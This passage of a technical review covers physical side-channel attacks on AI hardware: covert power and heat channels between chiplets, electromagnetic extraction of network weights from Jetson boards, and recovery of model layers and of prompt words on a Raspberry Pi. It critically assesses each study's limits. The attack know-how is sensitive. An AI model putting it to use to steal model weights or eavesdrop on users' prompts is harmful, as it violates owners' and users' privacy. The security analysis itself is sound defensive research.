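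The 2021 example had three loads. Each ampere drawn by a load lowered its own voltage by 217 to 227 millivolts and the voltage at each other load by 5 or 10 millivolts. The 10-millivolt drop occurred between the two loads furthest from the supply, because they shared the most wiring. When the sender's voltage changed by 47.9 millivolts, the voltage at each of the other loads changed by 1.12 millivolts, about 2 per cent as much. In simulation, this was enough to send data at 40 kilobits per second. Sending a billion eight-bit weights at that speed would take a little over two days.

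The percentage depends on the component values that Mustafa and Köse chose for a single chip, so it does not apply to an interposer. Even within their example, it is of limited help in judging the risk of spying. The equation is linear, so a single data value that moved the sender's voltage by 48 microvolts would move a neighbour's by only about one microvolt. The equation also describes average voltages after the circuit has settled, but a data value may be on its wires for only a billionth of a second, and the equation can't show whether such a brief change would reach the neighbour.

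The 2021 paper suggests that a chiplet might be able to sense its neighbours even without an antenna or an FPGA's rewirable logic, because some ordinary processors have built-in monitors that respond to changes in supply voltage. Mustafa and Köse give the example of IBM's POWER7+, which has five in every core, all readable by software. This does not establish whether such monitors are fast and precise enough to pick up another chiplet's data.

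*Covert Channel Communication as an Emerging Security Threat in 2.5D/3D Integrated Systems* (Miketic, Dhananjay and Salman, 2023) surveys covert channels and proposes a new one. A malicious program on a protected chiplet encodes a secret by raising and lowering its power use, and an attacker with physical access measures the power of the whole package. Activity on the other chiplets adds noise to this measurement. The attacker could avoid much of the noise by isolating the protected chiplet's voltage regulator, which may be inside the interposer. Miketic and colleagues expect the channel to be fast and accurate, but they neither simulated nor measured it.

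In this proposal, a person takes the measurements with a probe, so it provides no evidence that one chiplet can measure leakage from another. It does point to a trade-off in package design. Giving each chiplet its own regulator should reduce what neighbouring chiplets can sense, but it also creates a point where someone who opens the package could measure that chiplet's power with little interference.

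Miketic and colleagues also describe channels that use heat. In an earlier study, Dhananjay and Salman, with two others, simulated stacked processors in which a program on one layer sent data by warming the layer next to it. The link carried 200 bits per second with an error rate below 1 per cent, and the close contact between layers made it up to 3.4 times as fast as on a conventional flat chip. In a four-layer stack, other work running directly below the receiver cut the speed to 100 bits per second and raised the error rate to about 2.5 per cent.

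At 200 bits per second, each bit lasts five milliseconds, or five million clock cycles for a processor running at one gigahertz. Temperature over that time reflects the average power of a very large number of operations. It might show when a neighbouring chiplet is busy, but it could hardly reveal individual weights or activations.

### What a simulation can establish

Simulation can show that a physical path exists. In the model of Di Natale and colleagues, activity on one chiplet's power line produces a signal in metal on another, and the signal, though distorted, still carries the information about the key. A negative result would also have been useful, because if the key had been impossible to find with an exposed power line, no capacitors, no noise and perfect timing, it would be hard to believe that the same method could work in a real package.

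Simulation of this kind cannot establish that the leaked signal would remain detectable in a working package, because that depends on how strong it is relative to the noise and other activity around it. A more realistic model that included an actual chip's power layout, its capacitors and a noisy receiver could narrow the uncertainty, but the result would still need checking against hardware. Deric, Mitard and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques*, wrote that many proposed attacks on chiplets remained theoretical and that researchers still had to validate the threat models. That is still true of key recovery between chiplets. There is even less evidence that a model's weights could leak from one chiplet to another, since the only secret Di Natale and colleagues recovered was a single byte of a cipher key.

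## Weight recovery with a probe close to the chip

Researchers have recovered weights many times from a device on the bench with a probe beside it. This is the best position an attacker could have, so if weights are hard to recover from there, they should be even harder to recover from a neighbouring chiplet.

### From microcontrollers to accelerators

Batina, Bhasin, Jap and Picek began this line of work in 2019 by measuring the electromagnetic field of two microcontrollers and recovering the structure and approximate weights of small networks. *SoK*, a review of the field by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), lists the result as seven bits of each 32-bit weight.

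Other researchers attacked FPGAs, which run many operations at once. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021), a survey, describes two such studies from 2020. Yoshida and colleagues attacked a grid of multipliers similar to those in AI accelerators and needed 100,000 traces to find nine weights. Dubey and colleagues attacked a binarised network and needed about 45,000 traces to identify the correct weight value with 99.99 per cent confidence. According to the survey, Yoshida's group confirmed its answers by comparing them with the true weights, which a real attacker could not do.

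Image-recognition networks use kernels, small grids of weights applied at every position in a picture. A common size is three by three, or nine weights. According to Horváth and colleagues, most studies recovered a single kernel of this size and did not explain how to extend the method to networks with millions of weights. The attacker also had to know the network's structure and its exact inputs.

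*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) cites an attack called NNLeak that extracted full models from an AI accelerator, but does not mention how large the models were. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier attack that recovered weights from the first two layers of a network on a highly parallel accelerator. That attack worked only for filters with one input channel and one output channel. A colour photograph has three input channels (red, green and blue), and deeper layers often have hundreds.

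### Recovering weights from a small GPU

GPUs are harder targets because they run hundreds of threads (parallel strands of a program) at once, and each thread's timing varies from run to run. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023; published at USENIX Security 2025) was the first attack to recover weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. It was carried out on two Nvidia boards made for devices such as cameras and drones: the Jetson Nano, whose GPU has 128 cores, and the Jetson Orin Nano, whose GPU has 1,024.

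The attack relies on the way a GPU adds up a weighted sum. It cannot multiply every input by its weight and add all the products in one step, so it keeps a running total:

$$s_j = s_{j-1} + w_j x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is an input, $w_j$ is the weight that multiplies it, and $s_j$ is the total after step $j$. An attacker who knows the inputs and has found the earlier weights knows everything on the right-hand side except $w_j$. The attacker can therefore test one weight at a time, much as an attacker on AES tests one byte of the key at a time. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values. For 16-bit weights, Horvath and colleagues considered only values between −5 and 5, which left about 35,000 candidates.

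Their target was a version of EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network with about five million parameters (weights, plus constants called biases that the network adds to the sums). These are the totals they report:

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Layers attacked | first two | first |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |

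Recovering an average 8-bit weight from a GPU took about 300,000 traces, even with the probe close to the chip. By the inverse-square rule, that corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.007, so the signal from a single weight is very faint. The correlation is about twice the value for AES on a neighbouring chip with all the board's capacitors in place.

The attacker can reuse the same recordings for every weight, because each recording covers the whole layer. Collecting them took ten days on the Jetson Nano and one day on the Orin Nano. The analysis then took about six minutes per 16-bit weight, or 40 days for all 9,564 in sequence, although many computers could share the work.

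It is not entirely clear how thoroughly the researchers checked the larger total of 9,564 parameters. They plot the recovery of only a few individual weights, and they introduce the experiment as extracting "a kernel" from the first two layers, which would have far fewer parameters.

They also used random weights instead of trained ones. This is reasonable for testing whether weights leak, because the chip performs the same operations either way. But a network with random weights cannot recognise anything, so the experiment could not show whether a copy made from recovered weights would work. Trained weights also tend to cluster near zero, and the number of traces needed varied considerably between weights, so a trained network might be easier or harder to attack. The abstract's phrase "real-world convolutional neural networks" is accurate for the network's design but not for its weights.

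The attack on the Orin Nano stopped after one layer because a single instruction on its GPU multiplies four 8-bit inputs by four weights and adds all four products to the running total. In most layers, an attacker would therefore have to guess four weights together, with about 4.3 billion possible combinations. The first layer avoided this problem because the researchers used single-channel images, so each total depended on one new weight.

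An attacker who can choose the inputs can also get around the problem by setting three of the four inputs to zero, so that their weights have no effect. Horvath and colleagues did this with a separate single-layer network of 512 nodes, each with 784 weights. They again needed about 300,000 traces on average, though they show results for only one of the roughly 400,000 weights. In deeper layers the inputs are the outputs of earlier layers, so the attacker can influence them only indirectly. The researchers leave open whether the approach would work there.

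The attacker in this scenario can open the device, knows the structure of the network, and has an identical device to study beforehand. All of this is plausible for a camera or drone on general sale. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommends that users prevent physical access.

### Tensor Cores and chosen inputs

*BarraCUDA* targeted a GPU's general-purpose cores. Large language models do most of their arithmetic on Tensor Cores, separate circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered weights from these circuits for the first time. They again used a Jetson Orin Nano, this time running at 920 megahertz instead of 625.

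The network had only two layers. The researchers attacked the first and recovered all 288 of its 8-bit weights (32 kernels of nine weights each). Here too, each result depended on four weights, and they chose inputs so that only one of the four affected it. They expect an attack without chosen inputs to need more traces.

Most of the improvement over *BarraCUDA* came from a better leakage model. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps, and a warp multiplies the same weight by many different inputs at once. The earlier model predicted the power use of one thread and treated the rest as noise. The new model adds up the predictions for all the results in the warp that depend on the weight, so it explains more of the measured signal.

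The size of the improvement is unclear because *Kraken* gives two different averages in adjacent sentences. One is that the attack requires "only 300 k traces on average", and the other is that 100,000 traces are enough on average. The 300,000 could be *BarraCUDA*'s result, since it matches the earlier average for 8-bit weights on the same board. In that case, the new attack needs about a third as many traces. *Kraken* contrasts its 100,000 traces with the "millions" that *BarraCUDA* required, but those millions were for 16-bit weights or the most difficult 8-bit ones. Even with no reduction in traces, recovering weights from faster and more parallel circuits would be an advance.

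The attack needed fewer traces when the researchers used several points in time from the same trace. A network applies each kernel at many positions in an image, so the same weight affects the signal repeatedly during one run. By combining three of these points, they identified one of the weights after little more than 10,000 traces. They show this for only one weight, so the result may not be typical, but it suggests that the trace counts reported in this field depend as much on the method of analysis as on the chip.

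The need for chosen inputs is a serious limitation against language models. A user can choose the words in a prompt, but the model converts each word or part of a word into a fixed list of numbers before the first multiplication, so the user can't set individual numbers to zero. Horvath and colleagues conclude that the chosen-input attack will not work on such models. An attacker would instead have to analyse individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores, and the exact order in which these circuits add their products is unclear. Horvath and colleagues also report faint signs of weight leakage from a language model at a distance, but say that exploiting them is not yet practical.

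The attacker may not always need the whole model. Many developers adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights, a technique called LoRA, so only those weights are secret. Horvath and colleagues argue that this makes theft more feasible. The attacker has far fewer weights to recover, but even a small set for a language model usually contains hundreds of thousands, far more than the 288 in their experiment.

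### One exact weight, and structure without weights

Full-precision weights have 32 bits, so each has about 4.3 billion possible values. Earlier attacks often recovered such weights only to limited precision. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered one exactly from an Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller. It was the first weight in the first layer of a 67-weight network, and its value was 1.43.

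The researchers first recorded 50,000 traces while the chip ran 500 randomly generated versions of the network, and used these to learn what the signal looks like for each possible number of set bits in the product of the weight and its input. They then loaded the network with the target weight and tried to recover it from new traces. The attack found every bit correctly in 99 per cent of trials with 171 traces, and in all trials with 263 or more.

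Those success rates are for a single weight. Each of the 100 trials used a random selection from the same 5,000 recordings, so the rates do not show how often the attack would succeed with other weights. The researchers also used the same board for learning and for the attack. A thief would have to learn on one board and attack another, and small manufacturing differences could make the attack less reliable.

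Even here, some wrong values were hard to rule out, most of all the true weight divided by 2, 4, 16 and 256, because halving a number changes only a few of its 32 bits. When Fillo and colleagues processed the traces in the order they had recorded them, the attack chose a value 256 times too small until it reached trace 446.

The chip was an easy target in several respects. It ran at about 7 megahertz, and its program signalled the start of each run. It also carried out each multiplication as a long series of simple instructions, so the product affected the signal at several moments. At the five moments the researchers used, the correlation between the measured power and the number of set bits was 0.74 to 0.93, at least a hundred times the value implied by *BarraCUDA*'s average for 8-bit weights.

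In *AI Attacks AI*, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay (2025) present a "model recovery attack" on NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator design, but they recovered only the structure of a network and did not try to recover its weights. They put the smallest version of NVDLA on an FPGA, with Linux running alongside it, and recorded the power use of about 42 small networks. They used these recordings to train eight AI models, each of which estimates one or two features of a network, such as the size of its kernels.

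They then tested these models on LeNet, an early network for recognising handwritten digits. In 100 traces from its first convolution and pooling layers, the models identified each feature correctly 95 to 100 per cent of the time. The models were least accurate at telling whether a pooling layer, which shrinks the picture by merging neighbouring values, takes the average or the maximum of those values. The researchers could not distinguish the two types by eye.

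Most of the other features were easy to see in the recordings. Larger kernels take longer to process. The accelerator processes at most eight kernels at once, so the power trace shows a separate burst for each batch. For a layer with 500 outputs, the researchers could count 62 full bursts and a smaller one for the remaining four outputs. Gupta and colleagues expect the method to work on much larger networks but did not test any.

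They also note that recovering weights would require a different kind of attack, and the earlier work they review suggests this could be difficult on commercial AI chips. In 2021, researchers attacked Intel's Neural Compute Stick, a small AI accelerator, while it ran a binarised network. They found some correlation with the weights but could not recover all of them, although each weight had only two possible values.

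### The scale of the experiments

The table lists the main experiments. In all of them the researchers had physical access to the hardware.

| Study and target | Secret | Weights recovered | Traces | Prior knowledge and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshida and colleagues: multiplier grid on an FPGA | Integer weights | 9 | 100,000 | Structure, hardware design and inputs |
| *BarraCUDA*: Jetson Nano | 16-bit weights and biases | 9,564 (reported total) | Up to 20 million | Structure and inputs; identical device to study |
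| *BarraCUDA*: Jetson Orin Nano | 8-bit weights | 316 (reported total) | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million | Structure and inputs; identical device to study |
| *Kraken*: Tensor Cores of a Jetson Orin Nano | 8-bit weights | 288 | 100,000 or 300,000 on average | Structure; chosen inputs |
| *Guess My Weight*: Arm microcontroller | One exact 32-bit weight | 1 | 171 to 263, after 50,000 for learning | Structure; chosen inputs; same board for learning |
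| *AI Attacks AI*: small NVDLA on an FPGA | Structure only | 0 | 100 in the test on LeNet | Inputs; networks of known structure for learning |

The largest number of weights in the table is about 0.2 per cent of EfficientNet-B0, a small network. The same number would be about one in 100,000 of the weights in a billion-weight language model. Horváth and colleagues also point out in their review that success with a few layers may not extend to whole models, because errors in the weights of early layers can build up in later ones.

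Computing time alone would not necessarily stop a wealthy attacker. At *BarraCUDA*'s rate of five minutes per 8-bit weight, extracting a billion weights would take about 9,500 years on one machine, but about a year on 10,000 machines. Horvath and colleagues write that they lacked the computing resources to extract their own target in full, but that a well-funded company or state would have enough. The estimate assumes that every weight leaks as clearly as those in the first layer and that the attacker can test each one separately. No experiments on large models support either assumption.

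None of the targets is a data-centre package. The Jetson boards typically use 5 to 15 watts, while a processor drawing 2,000 amperes at 0.7 volts, the level Zahner and colleagues expect by 2028, would use 1,400. Most of the additional power would go into activity unrelated to the weight under attack, which could add noise to the measurements. *BarraCUDA* includes one test of heavier workloads, in which the Orin Nano processed 16 images at once instead of one. The number of threads rose fourteenfold, but 500,000 traces were still enough to recover a weight. *BarraCUDA* explains that a GPU this small can physically run only a limited number of threads at once, so most of the additional threads had to wait. A large GPU would run many more of them together, so the noise could increase much more.

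Horvath and colleagues suggest that an attacker could deal with a large GPU by using several probes, each close to one block of cores, but they did not try this. It could work in principle, because a small probe picks up less noise from the rest of the chip. An attacker who senses the shared power supply from a neighbouring chiplet would instead have to find the same faint signal after it had passed through the package's wiring and capacitors, mixed with the activity of the whole die.

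## Reading model structure, inputs and activations

An attacker may learn something useful without recovering a model's weights. A network's structure can help a competitor or someone planning another attack, and an eavesdropper may care more about a user's prompt than about the model. Researchers have recovered some of this information from far fewer recordings than a single weight usually requires, in one case recording from the next room.

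### Why structure needs less signal

A layer is easier to observe than a weight, mainly because it lasts much longer. Suppose a layer runs for ten milliseconds, or ten million cycles, on a chip with a one-gigahertz clock. To detect a slight difference in power between this layer and the next, an observer can average over all ten million cycles in one recording, which reduces random noise by a factor of about 3,200. For a weight that appears once per run, the observer would have to record ten million runs to average over as many cycles. The real advantage is smaller because some noise changes slowly and doesn't average out, as Giechaskiel and colleagues found when they lengthened their readings.

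A layer also produces a larger signal at the source, because thousands of circuits do the same kind of work at once. The capacitors suppress this signal less. The observer has to distinguish only perhaps a dozen common types of layer, compared with 256 possible values for an 8-bit weight.

The boundaries between layers are often visible as well. According to *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), a GPU must synchronise between steps of a network, and its magnetic signal drops sharply each time. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack on an FPGA accelerator in which each type of layer had a recognisable pattern, but they add that layers are harder to count on parallel hardware.

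### Counting tokens

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, running through the whole network for each one. These runs are among the longest patterns in the signal. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues placed an antenna 25 centimetres to a metre from an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model with about a billion weights. They could count the tokens by eye. When the model produced five tokens, the recording had five separate blocks, and the first was longer than the rest.

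The blocks also got longer when the card processed more prompts together, though not in proportion. An observer could therefore learn roughly how much work the card was doing and how long the answers were. On a server that batches many users' prompts, each block would reflect work for all of them, so the number of blocks would not necessarily reveal the length of any one user's answer.

### Identifying layers from across a room

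*Peering Inside the Black-Box*, by Xiao, Feng and colleagues, presented at a security conference in February 2026, describes a system called ModelSpy. It picks up radio emissions from a GPU and estimates the sequence of layers in the neural network the GPU is running, along with each layer's hyperparameters (settings such as kernel size). It can do this because the emissions vary in strength as the GPU reads and writes its memory, and different layers use memory in different patterns.

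Xiao and colleagues trained ModelSpy on 2,560 networks and tested it on 260 others, using five models of consumer graphics card. Recording the emissions took 0.12 seconds on average, whereas the weight attacks in *BarraCUDA* needed days of recording. They tested the effects of walls and distance with one of the cards, an RTX 3060 Ti.

| Test | Layers identified correctly | Hyperparameters estimated correctly |
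|---|---|---|
| Average of five cards, 1 metre away | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| One card, no wall | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| One card, behind glass | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| One card, behind wood | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| One card, behind concrete | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| One card, 5 metres away | about 87% | 81.7% |

Walls made little difference. For the concrete wall, the receiver was in a backpack in an adjacent room. Distance mattered much more. Accuracy was about ten percentage points below 97.6 per cent at five metres, and at seven metres the system identified only 42.3 per cent of layers correctly. The abstract gives the 97.6 per cent figure alongside "a working distance of up to 6 m", which could suggest that this accuracy holds at six metres.

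The percentages for layers are also less strict than they look. They give the share of the recording time that ModelSpy labelled correctly, so a long layer counts for more than a short one. Xiao and colleagues also counted how many layers would have to be added, removed or changed to correct each estimated sequence. The corrections averaged 14 per cent of the sequence's length, and reached 20 per cent for ResNet-101, an image-recognition network with about a hundred main layers. The abstract's claim to extract the "complete architecture" is therefore somewhat overstated.

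These mistakes may not matter much to a thief. Xiao and colleagues rebuilt four image-recognition networks from ModelSpy's estimates and trained them on the same data as the originals, which a thief might not have. All four came within one percentage point of the originals' accuracy. The researchers also used the estimated structures to design altered images meant to fool the original networks. These images succeeded more often than images designed with a mixture of standard networks, by about 20 percentage points on average.

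An attacker would do best with a card and software similar to the victim's. When Xiao and colleagues trained ModelSpy on one generation of cards and tested it on another, the average accuracy for layers fell to 70.5 per cent. It fell to 66.9 per cent when they trained it on networks running in the PyTorch software library and tested it on networks running in TensorFlow. Training on both libraries solved this problem. A busy Wi-Fi router one metre from the victim lowered the accuracy from 97.1 to 88.4 per cent.

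ModelSpy's test networks included versions of BERT, an early language model. Xiao and colleagues also show recordings of newer language models in which the main components are visible, but they did not reconstruct these models' structures. They expect difficulties with large models that run on several GPUs, because the receiver would have to separate the emissions of each GPU.

It is unclear how well the method would work on an AI package. The memory chips on a consumer graphics card are on the circuit board around the processor, while those in an AI package are within millimetres of the compute die. Shorter wires generally radiate less, so the signal could be weaker several metres away. A neighbouring chiplet would be much closer to the source, but Xiao and colleagues did not test whether one could pick up the signal.

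### Layer settings and hardware settings

In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) of NC State University reported even higher accuracy, 99.91 per cent, on the Edge TPU, a small commercial accelerator that Google makes for devices outside data centres. They used the chip's electromagnetic emissions to recover each layer's type, number of nodes, number and size of filters, and activation function. Their method does not need an AI model trained beforehand on known networks, so it can work on networks the attacker has never seen. They call the attack "model extraction", but the details they list do not include weights, so an attacker would still have to train the copy.

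*DeepTheft* (2024) needs no probe, because Gao and colleagues took their traces from power readings that a computer makes available to software. The attacker could be a program on the victim's machine, if the operating system lets it see the readings. The attack recovered network structures with high precision, according to Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*. These readings normally cover the energy used over many thousands of clock cycles, so they are poorly suited to finding a single weight, but this matters less for a layer that runs for milliseconds.

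An attacker who wants the weights from an FPGA accelerator usually also has to know two settings chosen by its designer: how many circuits work in parallel and how many bits each number has. *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (Lomet, Salvador and colleagues, 2025) recovered both from an accelerator that recognises handwritten digits. The accelerator had a dataflow design, in which all the layers work at the same time on different images, and this makes the signal harder to interpret.

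Lomet and colleagues identified the settings with more than 95 per cent accuracy from one trace, and almost perfectly when they averaged four. They did not know the input images, and the four traces came from different images. But there were only eight possible combinations of settings, and they had recorded examples of each in advance. They also put their sensor on the same chip as the accelerator and synchronised the two, which is a much better position than a neighbouring chiplet would have. The result matters most for custom accelerators, because an attacker can usually look up or buy a commercial GPU.

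### Recovering inputs, words and prompts

An attacker can test guesses about the weights if the inputs are known, or about the inputs if the weights are known. Many developers publish their models' weights, which may leave the user's data as the only secret.

*Leaking at the Edge* (Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, 2026) describes an electromagnetic attack that recovers inputs from Google's Edge TPU. Such devices often process fingerprints, faces or medical images. The researchers focus on devices that an attacker can easily reach, and consider such hardware attacks infeasible in data centres.

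Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, recovered words from a version of Llama 3.2 1B running on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. They placed a probe at the circuit board next to the processor. People often run models on their own devices to keep their conversations private, and the experiment tested whether this protects them sufficiently.

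The leak comes from the model's last step before it chooses a token. By then, the model has condensed the prompt and the answer so far into 2,048 numbers, called the final hidden state. It multiplies them by a table of weights with one row for each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, which gives every token a score. This step took about 22.5 milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi and used each of the 2,048 numbers in 128,256 multiplications. This repetition probably explains why one recording can reveal so much about values that may never occur again.

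In the first test, the model output one of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" or "depression". Alhalawani and colleagues trained an AI classifier on about 1,700 recordings of each word. The classifier identified the word in a new recording 97.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for guessing. With only 100 training recordings per word, it was right 66.1 per cent of the time.

In the second test, the system estimated the hidden state and used it to choose from all 128,256 tokens instead of from 50 words. It was right 94.3 per cent of the time, but this figure overstates its ability because the test used the same 50 words as before. The researchers also used the same wording for every prompt, so each word always produced the same hidden state, and the system had only 50 different states to learn.

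They therefore tried 25 words that were not in the training data. In the best version of the system, the correct token was among the top 100 guesses for 67 per cent of recordings, and its median rank was 54. These are good results for a vocabulary of this size, but the correct token was among the top five for 0.0 per cent of recordings. An eavesdropper would learn roughly what kind of word it was, but not the word itself. For "clinic", an earlier version of the system guessed related words such as "doctor" and "patient", which could still reveal that someone is asking about their health.

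Finally, Alhalawani and colleagues tried to reconstruct the user's prompt by giving the estimated hidden states to another AI model. The reconstruction contained the right keyword in 88.7 per cent of 1,024 tests. For example, when the prompt told the model to say "hello coping" and nothing else, the reconstruction was "Write 'hello coping' once, with no extra words." When the keyword was "sadness", one reconstruction had "sleep" instead.

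This does not show that an attacker could reconstruct an ordinary conversation. Every prompt in the test made the same request and differed only in one keyword, which was also the word the model was about to output. Anyone who had already identified the output would therefore have known the only part of the prompt that varied. However, the reconstruction model had not been trained on this wording of the request, so it did recover the general meaning of the instruction from the hidden state.

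The researchers also made the attack easier by fixing the processor's speed and having the computer signal when the relevant step began. Their training and test recordings came from the same collection, so the accuracy could be lower on another day or another device. They acknowledge that changes between sessions and in processor speed would make the attack harder. They leave GPUs, which do more work in parallel and run faster, to future research.

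### Detecting whether a neuron is on

The final hidden state is a set of activations, so Alhalawani and colleagues did estimate activations, though mainly for words the system already knew. Coqueret and colleagues measured a microcontroller's electromagnetic emissions to try to learn just one bit about each activation, whether the neuron was "on" or "off". Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is on if the number going into ReLU is positive and off if it is negative.

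For a group of 12 neurons, one trace gave the correct state 85.9 per cent of the time. A majority vote over seven traces of the same input raised the accuracy above 99 per cent, and a vote over 13 raised it above 99.9 per cent. Both of these higher figures match the standard formula for independent errors. Voting will help less if the same neuron tends to be misread every time.

Whether a neuron is on or off leaks strongly because the software computes ReLU by copying the number's sign into all 32 bits of a value. An "on" neuron and an "off" neuron therefore differ by 32 bits at that moment. The exact size of an activation would normally cause much smaller differences. The software takes the same time in both cases, which protects against timing attacks but not against this one.

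Coqueret and colleagues wanted to use the states to recover weights, since a neuron's weights determine which inputs turn it on. They report copying a 1.7-million-parameter network, with the copy matching the original on 93.2 per cent of test images. For their whole-network results, however, they assumed that the attacker could read every state perfectly from one trace, which their measurements did not achieve. The result is therefore not comparable with the *BarraCUDA* experiments, which covered a few thousand parameters.

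The assumption makes a big difference because the attacker needs about 40 correct readings in a row to find one input at which a neuron switches. Only 0.2 per cent of the inputs found would be right if readings were 85.9 per cent accurate, compared with 96.1 per cent if they were 99.9 per cent accurate. Even with perfect readings, copying the largest network took about 67 million queries. At 13 traces per query, the attacker would have to record almost 900 million traces, and some errors would remain.

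None of the studies described here read activations from a large accelerator. A large GPU evaluates thousands of neurons at once, so each would be much harder to pick out than on a microcontroller. Horvath and colleagues came closest, with a statistical test on the RTX 4090. They compared recordings of one fixed input with recordings of random inputs, 50,000 in total, and found a clear difference. This shows that the emissions depend on the input, but not that anyone could work out the input from them. The card was also processing 32 copies of the same input at once, which probably strengthened the signal, whereas a server would normally process 32 different prompts.

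### One weight from a metre away

In the same experiment, Horvath and colleagues also tried to identify individual weights at a distance. In the part of Llama 3.2 1B they targeted, the card adds eight products before it stores the result, so each stored number depends on eight weights. They assumed that an attacker already knew seven of the weights and had to find the eighth among 5,106 possible values.

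They recorded two million traces from 100 centimetres away, with glass between the antenna and the card, using 4,000 different inputs repeated 500 times each. They tested one weight from each of three weight tables in the model's first layer. The correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. One million traces recorded from 25 centimetres without the glass gave better results.

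The correct value would be among the top twelve by luck only about once in 425 attempts, so the results are good evidence that weights affect the emissions at this distance. It is less clear how often an attacker would succeed, because Horvath and colleagues present the three weights as examples and do not give a success rate. In two of the three cases, the attacker would have chosen the wrong value.

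The least realistic part of the test is the assumption that the attacker already knows seven of the eight weights. An attacker who knew none of them and tried every combination of these 16-bit numbers would face $2^{128}$ possibilities, as many as for a 128-bit AES key. Horvath and colleagues discuss a way to reduce the search, but it requires control over the numbers that the weights are multiplied by, and a language model's users do not have that control. They conclude that exploiting the leak at a distance is not yet practical.

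The measurements that the researchers describe as far-field may not all have been taken in the far field. They calculated that the far field begins about one centimetre from the card by assuming that the 2.5-centimetre die is the source of the radiation, an assumption they acknowledge may be wrong. If the signal came from a 30-centimetre length of the card, the same formula would put the boundary at about 1.5 metres, further away than any of their measurements. The signal could then weaken with distance differently than it would in the far field, so it is risky to use these results to predict what a receiver could detect from several metres away.

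## How neural networks differ from ciphers when measurement is perfect

Nobody has yet extracted a large model with a probe. Noise may be the only real obstacle, in which case better equipment and more traces would eventually overcome it. Or neural networks may be harder targets than ciphers even with perfect measurements. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* by simulating noise-free measurements.

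An observer with perfect measurements learns exactly how many bits are set, or how many have flipped, at every step of the computation. Fewer than ten traces were enough to recover a complete AES key, but 150,000 did not reveal every weight of a small image-recognition network.

### Exact copies and working copies

The small network has eight layers and about 550,000 weights, and it sorts small colour pictures into ten categories with 84.45 per cent accuracy. Each weighted sum accumulates as a running total, as on the GPUs described earlier, and the simulated trace contains one count for each new total. The observer has to find the weights in order, because predicting a total requires the weights already used in it, and predicting a layer's inputs requires all the layers before it.

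Qaiss and colleagues also attacked two larger image-recognition networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18. In this table, a working copy is one that classifies pictures about as accurately as the original.

| Target | Layers | Secret values | Traces for exact recovery | Traces for a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | One step of the cipher | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10 | None (a nearly correct key is useless) |
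| Small network | 8 | About 550,000 weights | More than 150,000 | 5,000 or 20,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million weights | Not reached with 40,000 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million weights | Not reached with 200,000 | More than 200,000 |

An attacker needed 5,000 traces to make a working copy of the small network when counting flipped bits, and 20,000 when counting set bits. The chip's design determines which count its power use follows, so an attacker can't choose between them.

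The low figure for AES is roughly as expected. A perfect count of the set bits in a byte carries about 2.5 bits of information, so three or four counts could in principle identify an 8-bit piece of the key. By the same arithmetic, five counts could identify a 16-bit weight among about 35,000 candidates. The first layer of the small network did need relatively few traces, even for exact recovery, but difficulties arose in later layers.

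The attack on ResNet-18 failed at the second-to-last layer. That single run took about 2,400 GPU-hours and cost more than $5,000, and the cost rises with the number of traces.

Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces needed for a working copy grows exponentially with the number of layers, but their evidence is weak. Going from eight to 11 layers raised the number fourfold. At that rate, a network with 21 layers would need about 2 million traces. The failure at 200,000 fits that pattern, but it would also fit many others. Within VGG-11, the number roughly doubled with each layer, from 500 for the second layer to 5,000 for the fifth. If it had kept doubling, the eleventh layer would have needed more than 300,000 traces, yet 20,000 were enough for a working copy of the whole network.

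### Why neighbouring weights look the same

All three networks used half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits. This format works like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits, so the gaps between the numbers it can store get wider as the numbers get larger. The gap is about 0.00006 around 0.1 and 0.0078125 between 8 and 16, which is 128 times as wide.

Suppose that a weight is 0.1. Half precision cannot store 0.1 exactly, so the computer uses the nearest available value, 0.09998. The next value up is 0.10004. Now suppose that the input is 1 and the running total has reached 8. The two candidate weights give

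$$8 + 0.09998 = 8.09998 \quad \text{and} \quad 8 + 0.10004 = 8.10004.$$

The computer can't store either sum exactly. The closest values it can store are 8.0938 and 8.1016, and both sums round to 8.1016. Because the stored bits are identical, even a perfect measurement can't distinguish the two weights from this input. The same stored sum results from 127 different half-precision weights, from about 0.0977 to 0.1055.

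Other inputs may distinguish the two weights. If the running total had been 0.02 instead of 8, the two sums would have been different. An exact attack on noise-free traces fails only when a wrong weight fits every trace as well as the right one, so each new trace could rule the wrong weight out. But when the running totals are large, many traces don't distinguish the two.

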